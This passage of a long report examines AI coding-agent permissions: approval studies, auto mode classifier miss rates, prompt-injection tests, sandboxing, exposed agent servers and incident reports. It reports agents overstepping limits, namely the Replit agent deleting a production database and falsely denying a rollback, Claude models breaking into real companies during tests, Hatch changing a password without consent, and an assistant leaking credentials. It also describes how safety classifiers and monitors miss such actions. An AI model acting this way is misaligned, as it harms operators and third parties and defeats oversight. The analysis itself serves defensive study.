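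The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. That may have made them more careful or led them to assume that nothing in the test could do real damage. The vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published it while making auto mode the default. The published results omit how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, even though a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

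Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using a model to grade each one for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These users had their own projects at stake, but they had chosen their permission mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

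Even an attentive reviewer needs enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it studied. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, and reducing the number of prompts would not solve that problem.

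### What people let an agent share

People also grant standing permissions that are broader than a task requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 online participants to train a simulated assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. They warned participants that a tool might be malicious or collect more than it needed.

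About 95% of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared data that a task didn't need, according to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*. Some were too strict in other cases and withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that required them. When the assistant asked for irrelevant data, the proportion of participants who chose to always share something fell from about 83% to 74%, so visible mistakes made people only slightly more cautious. The scenarios were hypothetical, so people may decide differently about their real bank details.

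The same team built a model to predict each participant's decisions, so that an assistant could answer permission requests on the user's behalf. The model matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when only its high-confidence predictions were counted. Because these figures measure agreement with participants, even a highly accurate model will share too much if it learns from people who do.

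### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

Auto mode's classifier judges each action by its own rules and the user's requests, not by the user's past approvals. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes or no. A second stage reasons about any action the first flags. Anthropic evaluated the classifier in March 2026 on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the figure measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
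|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous calls that the first stage had flagged. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would interrupt long tasks.

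The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use but also the least certain. It is based on 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the history on the server, but the classifier might treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

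Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August results are consistent with this. Auto mode missed far fewer dangerous actions than the testers did (17% compared with 86%), but the testers weren't careful reviewers, and a careful engineer might do better than both.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its surroundings. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

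Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran in bypass mode without it. The permission setting mattered more in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and the test left out the safeguards in both vendors' own browser extensions.

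Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop a package whose setup instructions include a command to run a second, malicious package. That command would look to the classifier like an ordinary step in running the tests.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

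In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with deliberately unclear scope. They wrote 128 prompts covering four operations tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets they seemed to cover and whether they concerned production systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools.

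The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one target that the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 19.8%.

These figures are much worse than Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, partly because the task was harder. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also holds jobs with almost identical names for other tickets or other people. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know which jobs are on the cluster and who owns them. The agent can look this up, but the classifier does not receive tool results.

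Ji and colleagues also defined a miss more broadly than Anthropic did. They listed the authorised targets for each prompt in advance and counted as a miss every allowed action that touched anything else. Cancelling the wrong job on a development queue therefore counted as much as cancelling the wrong one in production. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had later thought worth flagging.

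The classifier did not review 93 of the 253 actions. These were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode exempts because people can inspect them later through version control. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unsafe, and all 51 counted as misses. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 unsafe ones, or 70.3%. This rate is more comparable to Anthropic's 17%, but is still about four times as high. The unreviewed edits therefore explain only a small part of the gap, and the harder task and broader definition presumably explain most of the rest.

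The simulated environment may exaggerate the problem with file edits. Changing a local list of stored objects wouldn't usually delete anything from real cloud storage, but it could do damage in a project whose configuration files control live infrastructure, as is common. The file-deletion task produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would be 64%.

Auto mode made little difference overall. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, a difference of about four tasks. Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once, with one model, on the April 2026 version. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, but the additions it describes mainly concern repositories and data, so they may not help the classifier tell one person's cluster job from another's.

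### Commands whose effects the reviewer can't see

A second outside test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured harm that doesn't show in the text of a command. It used 682 coding tasks in which a careless response to a reasonable request would do damage. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval step.

They also built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a project file. Of these tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. In one case, the user asked for a database migration, and the migration command also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

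These percentages are the share of tasks that ended in harm. The total includes tasks where the agent never attempted anything dangerous, so the percentages aren't miss rates. Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna and used GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, as the agent. The experiment therefore tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships.

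To test whether more information would help, the team replaced auto mode's classifier with their own reviewer inside Claude Code, keeping the same models. Their system runs each command in a restorable container, then shows the reviewer which files changed, which credentials the command read and which connections it attempted. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. A more cautious reviewer would not have achieved the same result. In the team's own harness, a reviewer given only the conversation blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the hidden-tool tasks, compared with 1.0% for one that was also shown the effects.

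A hostile program could detect the system's trial run and avoid harmful actions until it ends. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox can block harm outside its boundary even if nobody recognises the command as dangerous. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure compares sandboxing with manual approval, not with auto mode, and Anthropic did not report how much harm the sandbox prevented.

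Fewer prompts would probably make people somewhat more attentive. A session that now has 100 prompts would have about 16, well below the 50 at which Anthropic's testers did worst. But the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on, so most of the safety benefit has to come from the sandbox boundary. Wang and colleagues also point out that approving sandboxed commands automatically is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

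A typical sandbox would have allowed the damage in both outside tests, because it occurred inside the project, where a coding agent has to be able to write. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent wrongly edited project files, and in Wu and colleagues' test, the hidden tools damaged them. Wu and colleagues left Codex's auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms they tested never cross the sandbox boundary.

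A sandbox is much better at preventing leaks. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a script described as a dependency check read the `.env` file and tried to contact outside servers. The connections failed because the container had no network access.

In its March article, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. Teams that allow network access to get around this lose much of the sandbox's protection against leaks.

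### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls that need a decision, and 1 in 1,000 of them is dangerous. **This rate is assumed**, since none of these studies measures how often agents attempt dangerous calls in ordinary work. The number that get through is

calls × dangerous rate × miss rate

With 100 dangerous calls in total, the miss rate in per cent equals the number let through. The sandbox row also assumes that half of the dangerous calls would do their harm outside the sandbox boundary, that the sandbox blocks all of those, that commands can't be retried outside the sandbox, and that people catch nothing at the remaining prompts.

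| Arrangement | Source of the miss rate | Dangerous calls let through | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | No review | 100 | None |
| Manual approval | All 1,053 testers | 86 | 100,000 prompts |
| Manual approval, late in a session | Testers after 50 prompts | 95 | 100,000 prompts |
| Auto mode | Tester study | 11 | About 400 harmless calls blocked |
| Auto mode | Anthropic's 52 real cases | 17 | About 400 harmless calls blocked |
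| Auto mode | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 81 | About 20,000 harmless calls blocked |
| Sandbox | Assumed | 50 | About 16,000 prompts |

The spread between the three auto mode rows matters more than any single figure. A company whose agents mostly write and test code might see results near the first two. A company whose agents clean up shared clusters on vague instructions could see results closer to the third, and would do better to name the exact targets in each request or limit the agents' credentials to those targets.

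If the dangerous rate were 1 in 10,000, every number in the third column would be a tenth as large, but the number of false alarms would hardly change. Even at the assumed rate, the first auto mode row has 89 justified blocks and about 400 mistaken ones, so fewer than one block in five stops anything dangerous. An administrator reading the log could easily conclude that the classifier is useless. The mistaken blocks do fairly little harm, though, because the harness returns each refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

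A company can also combine the sandbox with auto mode. If the classifier missed 11% of the 50 dangerous calls that the sandbox allowed, five or six would get through. The real number might well be higher, because the remaining harm is inside the project, where auto mode doesn't review file edits and a build script can hide what it does.

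## Observations of what users have allowed

The experiments on approval used tasks chosen by researchers. Settings files, usage data and internet scans show what people allow when they set up their own agents. This evidence covers many more people, but none of the samples is representative, and most of the figures record what an agent could do rather than what it did.

### Permission files on GitHub

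In January 2026 the security company UpGuard (2026) published an analysis of 18,470 Claude Code settings files collected from public GitHub repositories. All were `settings.local.json` files, which apply to a local project and usually hold the rules users save by choosing "don't ask again". UpGuard counted how many files contained each permission.

| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
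|---|---|
| Select changes for a commit (`git add`) | 32.6% |
| Search with `find`, which can also start other programs | 29.0% |
| Commit changes (`git commit`) | 24.5% |
| Delete files with any `rm` command | 22.2% |
| Download or upload with any `curl` command | 21.3% |
| Push commits to a server (`git push`) | 19.7% |
| Run any Python code | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript through Node.js | 14.4% |
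| Start a shell, which can run anything | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule.

UpGuard's press release of February 2026 describes the results less precisely, saying that almost 20% of developers let the agent automatically save changes to a project's main code repository. The matching figure in the analysis is the 19.7% of files that allowed pushes. A larger share, 24.5%, allowed commits, which stay on the developer's machine until someone pushes them. The press release also treats the share of files as a share of developers, but a developer has one such file per project, so the analysis doesn't support the phrase "1 in 5 developers". UpGuard warns that an agent with all three git permissions could publish code nobody has reviewed, but it doesn't report how many files combined them.

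The sample is also unusual because developers normally keep this file out of shared repositories. Developers who published it may be less careful than others, or may have had nothing sensitive in the project. Users who have never saved a rule probably have no such file, which makes permissions look broader than they are across all users. But users who always work in bypass mode have little reason to save rules, so some of the least restricted projects are probably missing too.

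A settings file also shows only part of the effective configuration. The same developer may have deny rules in a personal settings file or in managed settings, so the 1.1% may understate how many people use them. UpGuard also couldn't see whether a sandbox was on. A stored permission isn't necessarily still in use, since somebody may have allowed `rm` for one cleanup and never needed it again.

UpGuard sells a product that looks for overly broad permissions, so it has a reason to make its findings sound alarming. This probably affects the wording more than the counts, since other researchers can collect public settings files and repeat the count.

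Users did not necessarily choose the breadth of these rules. UpGuard explains that Claude Code offers to save a rule when someone keeps approving similar actions, and that this rule may cover a command with any arguments. A user who wanted to approve a few downloads can end up allowing `curl` for every address. The suggested rule works much like a default, and the files don't show whether a rule came from a suggestion or was typed by a developer.

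Developers do write restrictions, but often as prose. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and used a language model to pick out 870 security rules. Only about 4% to 16% had a matching control built into Claude Code, depending on how closely the control had to fit. "Never run npm publish" can become a deny rule, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" can't, because somebody has to judge what counts as a secret. This may partly explain why deny rules are rare in UpGuard's files. Yan's sample has similar weaknesses, since GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results ranked by relevance, and the method for finding rules missed about a third of those that a person found in complete files.

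### What Anthropic's usage data adds

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it cited two rates from real use of Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The bypass figure appears alongside others dated June 2026.

The 97% approval rate counts only prompts that appeared. Sessions in bypass mode produce almost none, and saved rules remove the prompts for many commands that a user would approve without thinking. Users still approved nearly all the prompts that were left. Anthropic contrasts this with plans, the outlines that Claude presents before starting work, of which users reject 39%. But users presumably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the contrast is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

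The 25% is the share of sessions in which people turned off permission prompts, so one person who opens many sessions a day counts many times. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions ran inside a container or virtual machine, where bypass mode can be a sensible choice. The figure therefore doesn't show how often people left an agent unconfined.

Anthropic also reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node.js, which is nearly the same in practice. It isn't clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 48% had let the agent run almost anything without a prompt; otherwise, about 24% had. Either figure could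 be consistent with UpGuard's lower percentages, because UpGuard counts files while Anthropic counts users, and a user with ten projects needs only one broad rule to be counted.

The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. This is the best evidence that permissions widen with use, which Wang and colleagues had inferred from the products' design. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic compared all active users at different dates and may not have followed the same people. The finding that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command is less informative, since a single click is enough for a user to be counted.

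These figures predate auto mode becoming the default in August. The broad allow rules that auto mode suspends stay in the settings files and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. For example, a developer who saved a rule allowing all Python code in spring and turns auto mode off in autumn gets that permission back without being asked to approve it again.

Anthropic can see how its whole product is used, which UpGuard can't. But nobody outside the company can check the numbers.

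### Agents and MCP servers on the open internet

Scanning companies contact addresses across the internet and record which services respond. They can find remote MCP servers and OpenClaw, which users manage through a control panel in the browser. A coding agent on a laptop doesn't normally accept connections from outside, so scans miss it.

OpenClaw's first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 on 7 April. Between those dates, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 on 31 January, and the blog longform.social says Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March.

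Other counts differ widely. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Its total soon passed 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, about eight times the Censys figure for that time. Because the scanners identify OpenClaw in different ways, growth can't be measured by comparing one company's number with another's.

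These figures do not show how many agents anyone could control. Most of the panels that Censys reached in January still required a token. But a panel with a token can be vulnerable for other reasons, and Techzine reports that most of the instances SecurityScorecard found were running versions older than the 29 January security fixes.

Sources disagree about why OpenClaw panels were exposed. Censys states that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. If so, users exposed the panels themselves. Techzine, reporting SecurityScorecard's findings, states that OpenClaw automatically listens on all network interfaces, which would make the default responsible. *ASTELD* also describes local-only access as the intended design, and attributes the exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment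 or deliberate choice. Censys and SecurityScorecard may have looked at different ways of installing the program, but their accounts don't settle the question.

In at least one case, a default and a user's decision together exposed private data. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports that OpenClaw by default trusted any connection from its own machine. That is reasonable on a laptop. But some operators put OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy, a web server that passes on requests from the internet, and OpenClaw then treated every visitor as local. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly obtained API keys, chat credentials and conversation histories through unprotected panels. He advised operators who use a proxy to set a gateway password or tell OpenClaw which proxies to trust.

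For MCP servers, the permissive default comes from the protocol, which doesn't require servers to authenticate clients. The developer chooses to put the server online, but Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that common hosting platforms give each deployment a public address and don't require a login.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of the increase was probably the scanner finding servers that were already online, because Censys had begun collecting this data only on 24 April. Censys read the list of tools each server advertised but did not run any of them. In 687 services, the tools appeared to offer control of the system, such as running commands. Some of these services may be decoys. Censys concluded that one server, which seemed to expose a company's production credentials, was most likely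 a trap for attackers or a fabricated test.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 7,973 live servers authenticate clients. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29.00% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was an internal customer database mistakenly put online without authentication, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records.

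Padilla found that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth may still require a token. The comparable figure in Zhou and colleagues' study is 69.55%, but the two studies found their servers in different ways, so the gap doesn't show a decline. Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run shell commands. This is the same as the number of system-control services Censys reported in April, so it may not be an independent count. His most useful result is that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later, which means any single count of MCP servers goes out of date within the week.

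### Whether later scans show improvement

The share of MCP servers with some protection may have risen. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg), an earlier study by the security company Knostic, reports 1,862 exposed servers, and all 119 that the team checked by hand showed their tools to anyone. In Zhou and colleagues' study, about 59% of servers required some authentication, but the 3,233 open servers still outnumber all those Knostic found. Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but there is no total from which to calculate a share.

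OpenClaw exposure may have fallen since April. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios article, gives just over 54,000 exposed panels in October, more than a third below the April count. The source is weak. If the count did fall, operators may have secured their panels or lost interest in the program. A scan can also miss instances after a name change if it searches by page title, as the January search did with OpenClaw's two earlier names.

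Exposure of AI software in general is still growing. Pogorelec reports that Censys found 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. An earlier preview of the same research, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, gave higher counts of 183,000 for October 2025 and more than 294,000 for early 2026. Censys evidently revised its counts, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. The trend isn't mainly in agents, however. The largest of the 44 products, with 113,926 hosts, is n8n, a tool for automating workflows that people also use to connect agents to other services.

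### What organisations report

Surveys can cover agents that no scan can find, but they rely on what managers know about those agents. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% of respondents therefore claimed visibility without saying they could audit every action.

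The article doesn't name a sponsor, but the only executive it quotes is from Illumio, which sells software for limiting connections between systems, so Illumio probably commissioned the survey. The results suit Illumio's business. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only a quarter said that explicitly defining what an agent may do was one of their two main controls.

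The gap between 84% and 49% shows that the answers depend heavily on the question. A security manager who has seen a dashboard of approved agents may honestly claim visibility without knowing what a developer saved in a settings file last week. People also can't report an agent they don't know exists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran a survey that was commissioned by the security company Token Security and received 418 responses. In that survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, according to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026). At least half of the respondents must have done both.

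### Why there is no overall rate

The settings files, usage data and surveys all suggest that permissions widen as people use agents. Anthropic found that a growing share of users had broad rules, and UpGuard found many permissions but few denials. In the October survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Help Net Security that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". None of the published figures follows individual agents over time, but researchers could do this with the settings files on GitHub, because public repositories usually keep earlier versions.

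It is much harder to estimate what share of all agents is unsafe. If a developer runs Claude Code in bypass mode inside a container that holds no credentials, each session counts toward Anthropic's 25%, although a mistake could do little damage. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home behind a router, with no sandbox and full access to his email, has a more dangerous agent. Yet he isn't in UpGuard's files or Anthropic's data, and no scan can detect his agent. To estimate an overall rate, researchers would need a sample that includes both kinds of user, and they would have to inspect each agent's effective configuration and the accounts and data it can reach.

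## Incident reports of access wider than intended

Incident reports describe harm that agents caused, while settings files and internet scans show only what agents could do. In some incidents, the agent had access that its operator didn't know about or hadn't meant to give. The harm required both a setting that allowed the action and an agent that took it. To separate these causes, one can ask whether the same agent would have done the damage under the intended setting, and whether a more careful agent would have done it under the faulty one.

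### Replit's shared database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes programs from users' descriptions. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. SaaStr reports that Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent also wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. He recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

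The agent could reach live data because the app had only one database. At the time, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. An agent needs permission to change test data while it develops an app, and on Replit that permission also covered customer data. SaaStr admits its team never expected this arrangement.

Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an over-broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during development. The agent had this access because the platform used a shared database, though their description could suggest that somebody had set a sandbox too loosely for this project. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, quotes Replit's announcement that its apps had until then used a single database for development and production.

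Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began giving apps separate development and production databases and, according to SaaStr, restricted the agent to the development database by default. Developers have to move changes into production themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. With this setup, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

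The code freeze was a separate problem because it existed only as text in the conversation. Replit responded with a planning mode that lets users talk to the agent without any risk to the code or data. SaaStr doubts that this amounts to a real freeze. The new separation also has a gap, because an app may connect to a database other than the built-in one. Replit currently advises users to check an app's stored secrets for such connections. A developer who adds the login for a live database to a development project could recreate the old risk.

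According to heise online, Lemkin played down the damage because the app was a demonstration, although the data was real and he had lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack dismissed the affair as mostly a social media storm, made worse by his readiness to believe the agent about the rollback. Neither point changes the evidence about the agent's access, which Replit confirmed. The agent's explanation of its own conduct is less reliable, because it generated the text about a "catastrophic error in judgement" afterwards and had already been wrong about the backups.

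### Cybersecurity tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional target and find hidden text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to the outside evaluator Irregular, had a live connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until July.

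In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and more detail on the others. The table combines the two reports.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Not given; it attacked after being unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared the fictional target's name, and deleted records | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
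| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Isolating the environments from the internet, as intended, would probably have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic believes it would have. The Claude models didn't have to break through any barrier to get online. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a test environment before attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

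The prompts made the open connection more dangerous because they included a false statement about the environment and set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now tells evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

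Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked outside evaluators to block internet access by default and to check the block before every evaluation. A monitor should end any run that leaves its declared scope. Evaluators should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when they can't reach the intended target. Both Opus 4.7 and the research model had failed to reach their intended targets before they attacked real companies.

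The company also reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. The connection at Irregular was the only faulty setting that caused serious harm.

### The same evaluator at other companies

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cyber Daily identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

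Counting each company's disclosure as a separate configuration failure would therefore exaggerate how common such failures are. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also got online and compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing it. It is unclear how that case relates to the Hugging Face attack. According to Semafor's unnamed source, Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests and won't restore it until it has a new process for containing them.

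The extent of the damage in Meta's case is less certain than the cause. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed person who said the model had changed the company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery pointed out that Meta confirmed the internet access and the exploited vulnerability but not those changes.

Google has also acknowledged an incident. *AI agents are going rogue*, an October overview in Tom's Guide, attributes it, like Meta's and Anthropic's, to a misconfigured test environment left connected to the internet. This identifies the type of setting at fault, but judging the model's conduct would require a record of what it did and what it had been told.

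Blaming the evaluator also leaves out the AI companies' own decisions. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's containment and anomaly detection, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. These questions are reasonable even if Irregular made the original mistake, because real-time monitoring by either company might have stopped a run after the model got online.

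### How much the faulty setting explains

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the model's disposition to act as its developers intend). It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September it said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models favoured evidence that allowed them to continue the attack.

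The revision came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance in the original run, because it continued in most of the repeated runs.

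Anthropic also recreated a misconfigured exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The same faulty setting can therefore be much less dangerous with one model than with another, though still far from safe. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

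Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. The test is further evidence of the model's part in such incidents. Even with correct network settings, an agent whose task requires the internet can have enough access to do harm.

Additional layers of protection would have helped to varying degrees. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of its three original incidents. Monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

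### Hatch and the contents of a mailbox

Hatch is Meta's internal name for a consumer agent that can shop, book restaurants and manage an inbox. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* cites a report by The Information about tests of Hatch among Meta's staff. In August 2026, an employee reported that the agent had accessed Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without consent.

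Unlike the models in Irregular's tests, Hatch was supposed to have access to real accounts. But many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read a user's mailbox and use a browser could take over accounts the user never connected to it. Kumari doesn't explain how Hatch changed the password, but Meta has reportedly built a vault for reset links and two-factor codes, which suggests it wanted to prevent such takeovers.

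Kumari proposes letting users choose separately whether an agent may read, draft or send messages. That could have prevented another reported incident, in which Hatch sent an email without permission. It might not have prevented the password change, since using a reset link requires only permission to read the message that contains it. Meta's other reported remedy is a "hard gate" that makes Hatch stop for approval before certain sensitive actions, which would help if those actions include changing a password.

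Other Hatch incidents were mainly errors of judgement. The agent transferred travel points to a hospitality account instead of doing the expected task, and it directed an employee to order from a scam website. A narrower mailbox permission would not have prevented either. Requiring human approval might have stopped the transfer, but the employee may well have approved the scam order because they had no reason to doubt the agent's recommendation. Meta has reportedly added checks for fraudulent websites.

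### Disclosures from October and November 2026

In November, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* described two cases found by a monitoring product from the security company NordLayer. In one, a project's instructions directed a coding assistant to a configuration file to get a single access token, but the file also held production passwords and credentials for internal systems. Over three weeks and ten sessions, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

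Keeping the token in a separate file would have prevented those leaks even if the assistant had behaved the same way. The assistant was more clearly at fault when it worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file and retrieved all the computer's environment variables, exposing further credentials. Moving the passwords out of the original file would not have prevented this exposure.

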